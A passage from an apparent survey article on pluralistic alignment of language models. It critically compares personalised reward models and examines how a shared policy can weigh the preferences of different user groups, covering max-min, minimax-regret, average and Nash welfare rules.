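Even so, the test made identification easier than it would be in practice. The earlier choices came from a small fixed pool of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, like a survey every new user fills in.

Other methods show similarly large gains when researchers build disagreement into the data. Chen and colleagues took Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, and added colour filters to create two groups with different tastes. At the strongest setting, their ideal-point model PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single reward function. Shen and colleagues' main test of MiCRo on HelpSteer2 left out pairs on which all the rated attributes agreed, so its results apply only to contested comparisons.

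### Simulated users from real countries

Chidambaram and colleagues ran a less artificial test with polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each of 32 questions, they drew a simulated user's answer at random from the poll results for that user's country, then picked one of the remaining options at random as the rejected answer. They used 1,500 users for training and 400 for testing. The pooled baseline is ordinary DPO, and the last column shows results for training one policy per country using the true country labels.

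| Accuracy | Share of users | Pooled DPO | EM-DPO | True countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Weighted average | | 73.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

EM-DPO is ahead in two countries and behind in two, and its overall gain is 0.3 points. Chidambaram and colleagues report no intervals, but the last column matters more because it shows that even a developer who knew every user's country would gain less than one point. A better clustering algorithm could therefore hardly have helped.

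For example, on one of their questions, 84% of Mexicans support using the army against drug traffickers, 13% oppose it and 3% give no answer. A perfect model of Mexican opinion would correctly predict 90.5% of the simulated choices on this question. A pooled model would do equally well if the other countries ranked the three answers in the same order, however much the percentages differed.

The reward margins, which measure how strongly a policy favours the chosen answers over the rejected ones, look much better for EM-DPO.

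| Reward margin | Pooled DPO | EM-DPO | True countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Indonesia | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Mexico | 1.19 | 1.56 | 1.23 |
| Pakistan | 1.19 | 1.62 | 1.18 |

EM-DPO even beats the policies trained on true country labels, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that it found further structure within countries. However, doubling all of a policy's reward gaps doubles its margin without changing any predictions, and extra rounds of training could have a similar effect. The evaluation also picks, for each country, the policy with the highest margin on that country's test data, which favours methods that produce several policies over those that produce one.

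### Real annotators

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. With one prototype, which amounts to pooling, it predicted 59.3% of held-out choices. This rose to 59.7% with five prototypes and was 59.5% with ten, each give or take about 0.1 percentage points. A much larger personalised model from earlier work reached 61.7%.

The data may have contained little disagreement. Chen and colleagues note that the summary project kept only labellers who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. In Pick-a-Pic's training data, more than one user labelled 12,487 image pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of them. Both projects gave people strict criteria, so the labels partly reflect how well people applied those criteria.

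The broadest re-test on real people is in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It covers 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM. The median user supplied 7 comparisons in Arena and 22 in PRISM. Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language models disagreed, which makes all the scores lower than they would be on ordinary data. They tested on 89 Arena users and 378 PRISM participants. The table gives accuracies in per cent with 95% intervals.

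| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 69.0 ± 5.3 | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
| Pooled plus personas | 69.0 ± 5.5 | 67.3 ± 5.5 | 61.5 ± 1.8 | 63.1 ± 1.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.3 ± 1.8 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 60.6 ± 5.6 | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 56.8 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| Group preference optimization | 53.9 ± 4.1 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 55.3 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.2 |

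Group preference optimization is a transformer that predicts a person's choices from embeddings of their earlier ones. Like VPL and PAL, it scores well below the pooled model, but the comparison isn't fair because the pooled model had much more training data. It learned from the unfiltered datasets, about 23,000 Arena comparisons and 43,500 from PRISM. The personalised methods need several comparisons from each user, and the benchmark's training split contains only 23 Arena users and 280 PRISM participants. The result shows that a model trained on many ordinary comparisons scores better than personalised models trained on few, but not whether VPL would add anything if it had the same data.

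The second row is a better test of personalisation, because the method adds information about the user to the pooled model without taking data away. Ryan and colleagues had a language model write a short persona for each user from that user's past choices, then included it in the reward model's input. Across the two datasets and three model sizes, including 70B, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.2 to +0.7 points. These results are compatible with no effect, though the intervals on Arena are too wide to rule out a gain of several points.

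### Better scores, same choices

Raj reports a clear gain on PRISM, but of a different kind. The method, PEBS, improves the personal lines that convert a shared reward into each participant's ratings. Because a line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, PEBS pulls it towards the population's line. The weight on the participant's own slope is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between people and V is the sampling error of this person's slope. If the two are equal, the slope lands halfway between the personal estimate and the population average. The offset gets a weight of the same form.

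Across 1,394 participants with at least six ratings each, the typical error on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate, unadjusted line for each person, and 23.3 with PEBS. PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the single line (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). The reduction was 7.6% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones.

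But the share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at exactly 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses gets the higher score. Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which cancel out of any comparison. Adjusting them alone cut the error by 7.5%.

The slopes do affect the model's confidence in each comparison, and the average log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median change was near zero, so the gain came from a minority of users with unusual rating habits. It could still help a developer who trains on the size of reward gaps, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what different people like.

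Raj also describes relabelling PRISM's comparisons with the corrected rewards and training a new policy on them. Accuracy on new users rose by 12.9 points with one base model and 8.8 with another. Personalisation probably doesn't explain the gain, because the new users had no personal lines. The corrected rewards rank two responses rated by the same person in the same order as the uncorrected rewards do, so relabelling without PEBS should work equally well. The gain probably comes from replacing noisy human labels with a model's more consistent ones.

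Raj's comparison includes two newer results. P-GenRM, which groups users around learned prototypes, predicts PRISM ratings better than PEBS does. On Ma and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences, the best reward models reach 75.9%. Neither result measures the gain over a pooled model trained on the same data.

### What determines the size of a gain

A simple model explains most of the spread. Call a comparison contested if people's underlying tastes differ on it, and let c be the share of comparisons that are contested. On those, a minority m prefers the less popular response. Everyone picks their favourite with probability p. A pooled model that always predicts the majority's favourite is right about the majority with probability p and about the minority with probability 1 − p. A model that knows everyone's taste is right with probability p throughout. The most that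 personalisation can add to overall accuracy is therefore

c × m × (2p − 1).

In Poddar and colleagues' two-type test, c is 1, m is one half and p is 1, so a gain of up to 50 points is possible. VPL gained 25 points with GPT-2 and 29 with Llama 2.

In a more ordinary population, 300 of 1,000 comparisons might be contested, with a quarter of people in the minority on each, and everyone might pick their favourite 80% of the time. These numbers are invented but plausible.

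| | Pooled model correct | Perfect knowledge of tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 700 uncontested | 560 (80%) | 560 (80%) |
| 300 contested | 195 (65%) | 240 (80%) |
| All 1,000 | 755 (75.5%) | 800 (80%) |

A 15-point gain on contested comparisons is a 4.5-point gain overall. If the method achieves only a third of the possible gain, as VPL may have done with four types, the improvement is 5 points on contested comparisons and 1.5 overall. A 1.5-point gain on PRISM would be smaller than the margin of error in Ryan and colleagues' test.

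The same dilution appears in the published data. In the Pets dataset, where users disagree only about dogs and cats, VPL scored 100% on that pairing and the pooled model scored 63%. Over all six pairings of animals, VPL scored 100% and the pooled model 95%. For UltraFeedback, a 25-point gain on 4,000 of the 64,000 pairs would average out to about 1.6 points over the whole set if the models tied on the rest.

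Nobody knows c for real chatbot users. The shares of divided pairs in MultiPref (39%) and HelpSteer2 (24%) include some noise. Four people with identical tastes who each pick their favourite 80% of the time would fail to agree unanimously on 59% of pairs.

How much of the possible gain a method captures depends on how many labels each person supplies. When Kim and Kim cut the number of earlier choices per user from a maximum of eight to between two and four, SPL's lead over pooling fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. PEBS did worse than the population's line when each person gave about three ratings, and better when each gave five or more. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, fitting several prototypes was less accurate than fitting one when people supplied too few comparisons. Ryan and colleagues found that a 70B model prompted with a user's personas and examples gained about 0.8 points for each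 extra comparison from Arena users. They suggest that PRISM comparisons are less informative because several often come from one conversation.

VPL and SPL tolerate some noise in the earlier choices. VPL still beat pooling on the filtered data when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the answers it used to identify the user, and longer histories made it more robust. When they flipped half, the answers carried no information and VPL matched the pooled model. SPL scored 61.4% instead of 61.6% when Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the labels. They must have scored it against the unflipped labels, because flipping a quarter of the test labels as well would have reduced 61.6% to about 56%.

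Noise in real test labels, however, shrinks every measured gain. If people pick their true favourite 80% of the time, a model that improves by 5 points at identifying favourites improves by only 3 points at predicting their choices.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. The ten people who judged the same pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choice 68% of the time. If every choice is equally noisy, no model of stable tastes can predict more than 80% of such choices. If people were instead certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. The ceiling therefore lies between 68% and 80%. Raj's shared reward model predicted 64% of choices by PRISM participants it had never seen. If those participants are about as inconsistent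 as the ten people, all improvements together could add at most 4 to 16 points, including gains from better judgment of qualities that everyone values.

### A benchmark that would settle it

At a minimum, researchers should train the pooled and personalised models on the same comparisons by the same real people, starting from the same base model, so that the only difference is whether the model receives the user's earlier choices. They could also give the personalised model a stranger's earlier choices as a control. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the gain doesn't come from information about the user.

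Community Alignment has enough data for this, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. Researchers could hold back 20 of each person's comparisons for testing and give the model 0, 5, 10, 20 or 40 of the others. They should report accuracy on all comparisons and separately on the contested ones, using other annotators' labels to decide which are contested. Testing only on pairs where the models disagree, or where simulated users are designed to conflict, would bring back the problem with the filtered tests.

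The test also has to be large enough to detect a small gain. If the two models make different predictions on 10% of comparisons, measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 3,800 independent comparisons. One person's choices are not independent of each other, so the test needs more than that, but 500 people with 20 test comparisons each would probably be enough. Researchers should calculate the confidence interval by resampling people instead of individual comparisons. Asking each person to repeat a few comparisons some days later would show how close both models are to the accuracy ceiling set by people's own inconsistency.

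A better score on this benchmark would still not guarantee better responses. Raj cites work by Rezk and colleagues on personalised preferences, in which the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31.

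## Training one policy for the worst-off group

When groups want different things but must share one policy, a developer has to decide how to weigh their interests, even with a perfect reward model for each group. Training on the average reward lets a large group's small gains outweigh a small group's serious losses. The egalitarian alternative is to judge a policy by how well it serves the group it serves worst.

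John Rawls gave the best-known argument for rules of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own position in it, and argued that they would accept inequalities only if the least advantaged benefited from them. By analogy, someone who didn't know which type of user they would be might want the worst-served type to do as well as possible. The analogy is stronger for the student who never hears about a Pell Grant than for the reader who gets a longer answer about sleep than they wanted. Rawls also compared people by income, liberties and opportunities, whereas a reward model only estimates what they like.

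Chakraborty and colleagues take their version of the rule from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. As Sen's work explains, helping the worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of welfare to identify who that is, whereas maximising a total only requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's loss. Pairwise choices contain no information about levels of welfare.

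### The max-min loop

The max-min objective is

maximise minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where rᵤ is the reward function of group u. Chakraborty and colleagues first learn the groups and their reward models by expectation-maximization with hard assignments. They then repeat three steps:

1. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
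3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization).

As the lowest group's reward rises, another group may become the lowest, and the next update then works for that one.

The lowest group reward equals the lowest weighted average of the groups' rewards over all possible weights. A standard minimax argument uses this to show that the policy that maximizes the lowest group reward also maximizes one particular weighted average. The weights depend on the groups' rewards, not on their sizes, and any group whose reward under this policy is above the minimum has a weight of zero.

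Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on their three pairs of GPT-4 annotator groups. GPT-4 also judged each trained policy's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B model. Each cell gives the win rate for the two groups in a pair. The second group is the minority in the 10:1 data.

| Pair | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 data | Pooled, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: elementary / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
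| P2: concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3: friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The gap between 60.0% and 45.1% reflects a difference in training data as well as in training rule. The max-min runs used evenly split training data, so the fair baseline is the pooled model trained on 1:1 data. Max-min beats that baseline in all six comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. If each win rate is based on 50 judgments, its standard error is about seven points.

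Both groups in each pair preferred the max-min policy to the original model, even though they followed nearly opposite instructions. Some of the improvement therefore probably suits everyone and has little to do with fairness.

Chakraborty and colleagues did use unbalanced data in their film-review test on GPT-2, with an 80/20 split. The max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups. Neither language-model test shows what max-min does when a majority and a small minority want opposite things. The hard part there might be learning the minority's reward function, since a minority of one in eleven would have had only five or six of the 60 training annotators.

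### Three responses and an arbitrary zero

Suppose a policy must choose one of three responses, and group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. The table shows each group's regret relative to its favourite response, which is X for group A and Z for group B.

| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 5.6 |
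| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 | **4.0** |
| Z | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | **5.2** | 4.8 |

Maximising the average reward selects X, maximising the lowest reward selects Z, and minimising the largest regret selects Y.

Adding 3 to all of group B's rewards makes them 3, 8 and 8.6. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, but the lowest rewards for X, Y and Z are now 3, 6 and 5.2, so max-min switches from Z to Y. The regrets don't change, because group B's reward for each response and its reward for its favourite both rise by 3. Average reward still selects X, because every response's average rises by 0.6.

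A language model can also randomise between responses. The best max-min policy then gives Z 71% of the time and Y 29% before the shift, and Y 78% and X 22% after it. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives Y 62% of the time and X 38% both before and after the shift.

This is a practical problem for the max-min loop, which compares the raw outputs of separately fitted reward models. Park and colleagues discuss translation independence, which requires that shifting the reward functions not change the choice. Max-min meets this condition if every group's rewards shift by the same amount, but not if only group B's rewards shift. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) fix the zero point by adding the same constant to every group's reward, and they warn that the choice of constant can change which policy maximises welfare. A shared constant can't change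 the max-min choice, but using one assumes that the groups' zero points match.

### What normalization can fix

Any rule that sets each group's zero point by reference to something in the data removes the arbitrary constant, but the result then depends on which reference the developer chooses.

One option is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If that policy gives X, Y and Z equally often, Y minimises the largest loss to any group, so max-min selects Y. But if the reference policy always gives X, any change makes group A worse off, so max-min on gains keeps X, and a model that already favours the majority would continue to do so.

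Another option is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. Max-min and min-max regret then become the same rule, because regret is 1 minus the reward. In the example, this rule selects Y. But the choice can change when a response that nobody should ever receive is added. If a fourth response has a reward of −90 for group A and 0 for group B, group A's rescaled rewards for X, Y and Z all become at least 0.95, and the rule selects Z instead.

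Rescaling also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. For the Pell Grant, it would make the majority's minor annoyance count as much as the minority's urgent need.

Using regret avoids the zero-point problem, but the result still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. If group B's rewards were half as large, the largest regret would be 2.8 under X and 4 under Y, so the rule would select X. If they were ten times as large, it would select Z. Estimated reward gaps also depend on how consistently people choose. If group B's annotators hurried and chose less consistently, their estimated gaps would shrink, and the rule could select their least favourite response.

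A developer would need another kind of data to find out how much a response matters to different people. People could choose between responses that come with a shared drawback, such as a waiting time, although a one-minute wait doesn't matter equally to everyone either.

### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues build a policy from the type-specific policies that EM-DPO produces. If πₖ is the policy for type k, the regret of that type under a shared policy π is

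Rₖ(π) = E over πₖ of [β ln(πₖ / π₀)] − E over π of [β ln(πₖ / π₀)].

The method uses the log ratios as rewards, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), so it needs no separate reward models. Regret here excludes the KL cost, so it can be negative. The KL penalty keeps πₖ from fully maximising type k's reward, and a shared policy that moves further from the reference can sometimes score higher on that reward. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero and minimise the worst-off type's regret plus the usual KL penalty.

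Solving this directly means generating new responses at every step and scoring them with every type's policy. The reported results come from a cheaper approximation:

1. Give every type the same weight wₖ.
2. Weight each annotator by Σₖ wₖγᵢₖ, where γᵢₖ is the annotator's responsibility for type k.
3. Train the shared policy with weighted DPO for 250 batches.
4. Compute each type's regret, set wₖ in proportion to exp(ηRₖ), and return to step 2.

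The idea comes from the multiplicative-weights method for two-player games. One player adjusts the policy and the other shifts weight towards the types that the policy serves badly. The standard method multiplies each type's weight by exp(ηRₖ) in every round, so a type with persistent regret keeps gaining weight.

On the opinion-poll data from four countries, the regrets were:

| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Largest |
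|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Uniform sampling from the type policies | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |

The largest regret was 46% lower than under plain DPO. Mexico, the worst-served country in every row, supplied 30% of the simulated users, twice Britain's share. On the personality data, the largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for plain DPO and 6.26 for uniform sampling. Chidambaram and colleagues say this almost halves the regret, which is true only in comparison with uniform sampling.

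Something other than the reweighting may have reduced the regret. The published update leaves out the old weight, and η is only 0.01, so a type with a regret of 3.5 would get 4% more weight than a type with none. Even if the weights accumulated over all 20 rounds, the first type would end up with only about twice the weight of the second. When all types have equal weights, all annotators do too, and the method is the same as plain DPO.

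Under the listed settings, the shared policy also trained on about 160,000 comparisons, which is more than three passes through the 48,000 in the data. The settings for EM-DPO specify a single pass. If plain DPO also made only one pass, the shared policy's longer training could explain much of why plain DPO had higher regret. A plain DPO run of the same length as the shared policy's would show how much the weights contribute.

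Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a version that trains no new policy. It solves a small zero-sum game over a table of regrets to choose how often to use each type's policy. This is fast, and they prove that it converges to the best mixture, but the mixture can't produce a compromise that none of the existing policies gives. If group A's policy always gave X and group B's always gave Z, the best mixture would have a largest regret of 2.58, compared with 2.49 for a policy that could also give Y. The difference is small but would grow if Y were a better compromise.

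### When the groups are known

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the data already record each annotator's group, so there are no hidden types to find. (The abbreviation GRPO, which they use for their method, now usually refers to an unrelated one called group relative policy optimization.) They minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss:

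minimise max over g of L(π, g).

At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from group g, which supplied N_g of the N comparisons, and computes its loss ℓ. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(ηNℓ / N_g), rescales all the weights to add up to one, and takes a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight times N / N_g. The factor N / N_g makes up for drawing small groups less often. If the loss is convex in the policy's parameters, as when training adjusts only the last layer, the average policy's worst-group loss approaches the optimum as 1/√T over T steps.

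Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can give group A response X and group B response Z, and neither group has to compromise. They show that the best robust policy is therefore the ordinary best policy for each group separately. The weights can still fix unequal learning, which occurs when a group has little data or harder questions. They acknowledge that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

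They tested a squared-loss version of the method with Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, it improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between the groups. The weights rose for the two groups that the model predicted worst at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, these are Egypt and Japan. They had 570 and 712 examples, while China had only 309, so a lack of data doesn't explain why they did badly. The preferred answer in each example was the country's most popular one, so the method could not protect people who chose a different answer.

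Narrowing the gap between groups is different from improving the result for the worst-off group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), DPO training on matched budgets improved the fit to every group's survey answers but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. Under a max-min rule, this is a problem only if another policy would have served the worst-off group better.

The lowest achievable loss differs between groups. A group that always chooses at random has a loss of at least 0.69, whatever the policy does, while a group that picks its favourite 90% of the time can get down to 0.33. With a random group in the data, the policy at the start of training, which predicts 50% for every comparison, already achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss, so learning what the other groups want can't improve the objective. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss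 would fix this, just as regret fixes the zero point of rewards.

### When one group dictates the policy

Suppose that 1% of the users in the X, Y and Z example dislike everything, with rewards of −20 for X, −20.1 for Y and −20.3 for Z. Max-min then selects X because only the worst-off group's rewards affect its choice, even though this group hardly cares which response it gets. Min-max regret still selects Y, since this group's regret is at most 0.3 for any response.

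A different small group can determine which response min-max regret selects. If the 1% have a reward of 50 for X and 40 for Y and Z, they are better off than everyone else whichever response is chosen, so they don't affect the max-min choice. But any response except X gives them a regret of 10, so min-max regret selects X. An estimated gap of that size need not reflect strong preferences. When annotators never contradict themselves, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, and only regularisation or early stopping keeps the gap finite. A group could also exaggerate its preferences on purpose. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods of this kind don't always give annotators an incentive to answer honestly.

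A developer can limit the damage by capping reward gaps or by mixing the two objectives. Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixture that gives weight 1 − χ to the average loss and χ to the worst group's loss. Applying the same weighting to the original rewards for X, Y and Z selects X when χ is below 0.31, Y between 0.31 and 0.72, and Z above 0.72. The developer still has to choose χ, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to tune it.

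Estimation error is harder to deal with, because taking the minimum tends to select a group whose reward is underestimated. If ten groups are equally well off and each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the lowest estimate will be about 0.46 too low on average. The policy is then trained for whichever group had the lowest estimate, even though that group is no worse off than the others.

Zhong and colleagues judge each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, which stops a policy from exploiting an overestimated reward. Under max-min, though, this also lowers the apparent welfare of groups with little data, so the most uncertain estimates gain even more influence. Collecting more labels from those groups reduces the uncertainty. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider datasets in which AI simulators supply most of the labels.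 They direct the limited human labelling towards the people for whom it would help most, taking into account how well the existing labels represent them.

Evaluations have the same problem. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines the worst-group gains reported when developers choose among prompts for text classifiers. On one dataset of online comments, the gain was no larger than chance would produce. On another, a real improvement for Amharic didn't show in the worst-group score, because a different group had become the worst. The paper recommends reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start, which would make results like those for MaxMin-RLHF easier to interpret.

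Max-min training can even give the worst-off group a lower score than another method would. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, object that it discards the training signal from every other group. Their alternative, adaptive weighting, includes all groups but gives more weight to those with low scores in recent rounds. A group whose recent score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. They scored three small models on how closely each model's predicted answers matched each group's estimated survey answers. On the international survey, adaptive weighting gave both a higher average and a higher worst-group score than max-min for all three models. This did not always hold on the American survey. For example, when Llama-3.2-3B had to rank the answers, max-min did slightly better for the worst group (0.294 against 0.285) and clearly worse on average (0.434 against 0.499).

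These scores run from 0 to 1 and use the same formula for every group, so the experiment avoids the arbitrary constants of separately fitted reward models. Its results support using information from every group during training, even if the developer's only goal is to help the worst-off one.

### Should the size of a group count?

In the sleep example, with β at 1 and an even reference policy, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives each answer half the time. Both groups then have a regret of 0.51. Under the pooled policy, the 80% majority has a regret of 0.10 and the minority has 1.16, so switching to the half-and-half policy raises the average regret per person from 0.31 to 0.51. The half-and-half policy would still have the smallest worst-case regret if only one person in a thousand wanted short answers.

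An egalitarian can reply that weighting groups by size is what left the minority badly off in the first place. There is also a statistical reason to ignore size, because even repeated labels can leave a minority's share very uncertain. Max-min doesn't use the shares, so errors in estimating them can't affect it. It also stays the same if an algorithm splits one group into two identical types, whereas an average that weights each type equally changes.

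These replies are more convincing for groups that a developer has independent reasons to protect than for types that an algorithm has found. Splitting a group into slightly different types gives max-min more candidates for the worst-off group, and with enough types the policy would serve the few least satisfied annotators. A minimum group size prevents this, but it makes the rule depend on size, which it was supposed to ignore. Shirali and colleagues argue instead that a single policy should follow the average reward across types, which is one of several other ways to combine the groups' rewards.

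## Averages, Nash welfare, voting rules and ensembles

### The case for the average

Rawls's thought experiment can also support the average. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies who had an equal chance of being anyone in the society they chose. That person's expected welfare is the society's average welfare, so Harsanyi concluded that they should maximise the average. Judging a society only by its worst position makes sense for someone who acts as if they were certain to end up there. Rawls rejected the assumption of equal chances, because people who know nothing about their position have no grounds for treating every position as equally likely.

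Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need the thought experiment. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles follow the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's choices do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Bradley-Terry rewards describe how consistently people choose between responses, so they are not the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, which describe how people feel about gambles. The theorem otherwise seems to fit, because a policy is a gamble over responses. A developer could measure Harsanyi's utilities more directly by asking whether someone would rather always get a medium-length answer or toss a coin between a long one and a short one.

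Shirali and colleagues derive the average differently. They combine the types' rewards for a response into one score with a function f, and require that the best policy not depend on the arbitrary constant in each type's rewards. Raising one type's reward by a given amount must then raise the score by the same amount whatever the starting point, so f must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

This rules out Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards, and max-min on raw rewards. But the theorem covers only rules that score a response from the rewards for that response alone. Regret also depends on each type's favourite response, so the theorem doesn't rule out minimising the largest regret. Nor does it determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues consider equal weight for each person the natural choice, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

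With equal weights, a 5% group's preference prevails over everyone else's only if its reward gap is more than 19 times as large as theirs. If the others' gap is 1, the group's must exceed 19, so its members would choose against their preference less than once in 180 million comparisons, a rate no dataset could establish from choices on that pair alone.

### What the average needs from annotators

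Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average in general, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much annotator information would help. With two labels from each person, a developer can correct direct preference optimization (DPO) for disagreement. If m is the average reward gap and V is its variance across people, then

share choosing A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V.

Ordinary DPO in effect uses only the first term. To estimate V, the developer uses paired labels to estimate the variance in people's choice probabilities, then divides it by σ′(m)². In a simulation with three types, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward, which ordinary DPO had ranked too low.

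The approximation works best when people differ only moderately. In the sleep example, the true choice rate is 74%. The first term alone gives 79%, and adding the second gives 64%, which is further off.

A developer can learn the average exactly if every type labels every pair. When the types are equally common, the developer does this by keeping only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose two types have gaps of +3 and −1. They agree on A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256 and on B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. A therefore wins in 88% of the agreements, which is σ(2), where 2 is the sum of the gaps. The same calculation works for any number of types.

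Discarding every pair on which the types disagree wastes a lot of data. The two types in the example disagree on 71% of pairs, and ten indifferent types would agree on only about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair with disagreement. In their relabelled HH experiment, training on unanimous labels raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would take 12 labels per pair on average if the types were indifferent.

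The solution is to fit a reward model for each annotator type, average the models and use the result to relabel the data. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to recover the types first, so averaging still has the problems of mixture models.

### Nash welfare and its relatives

Zhong and colleagues place the average and the worst-off rule in one family. If V₁, …, V_M are the groups' average rewards under a policy, its welfare is

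((1/M) Σ Vₘ^α)^(1/α).

Setting α to 1 gives the average, and letting α fall towards minus infinity gives the lowest reward. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean,

(V₁ × V₂ × … × V_M)^(1/M),

which is Nash welfare, after John Nash's theory of bargaining. (Nash learning from human feedback is a different method.)

Nash welfare, the product of the groups' rewards, is attractive because only proportional changes matter, so doubling one group's reward makes up for halving another's. Multiplying all of one group's rewards by ten multiplies every policy's score by ten, which doesn't change which policy scores highest. The groups' rewards therefore don't need a common unit, as they do when averaged. A policy that gives any group zero reward scores zero, however well it serves the rest.

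However, Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each group's rewards. Suppose response P gives two groups rewards of 9 and 1, while Q gives both groups 4. Q has the higher product, 16 against 9. Adding 5 to every reward makes P the winner, by 84 to 81. As the constant grows, Nash welfare ranks responses more like the average does, so a developer who adds a large constant to keep all rewards positive loses much of the protection for small groups. Park and colleagues note that subtracting each group's lowest reward would remove the arbitrary constant, though the result then depends on which bad responses are included.

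Zhong and colleagues illustrate the rule with three options. Half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. All three have the same average, but B has the highest product. B is the sole winner only because Zhong and colleagues exclude random policies here. A coin toss between A and C would also give each half an expected reward of ½, so it would tie with B.

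They also ask how much welfare a developer loses by learning each group's rewards from n comparisons. The loss is at most proportional to

C\* √[(r² + d r² ln d / M + ln(M/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of features, r is the number of shared directions in which the groups' tastes vary, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C\* measures how well the data cover the best policy. The formula is the same for the average, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule, though C\* depends on which policy each rule considers best.

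Learning each group separately would replace the expression in round brackets with roughly d, so sharing data has a better guarantee only when there are more than about r² ln d groups. With 4,096 features, that means at least nine groups even if r is 1, so sharing has no better guarantee for a developer with three or four groups. The bound may be pessimistic, though. A simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and three shared directions also has too few groups to meet the condition, yet sharing beat separate learning at every sample size. The policy trained for Nash welfare also beat a pooled reward model on both the average and the worst-off group's reward.

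Park and colleagues use a different family:

(1/α) ln((1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ)),

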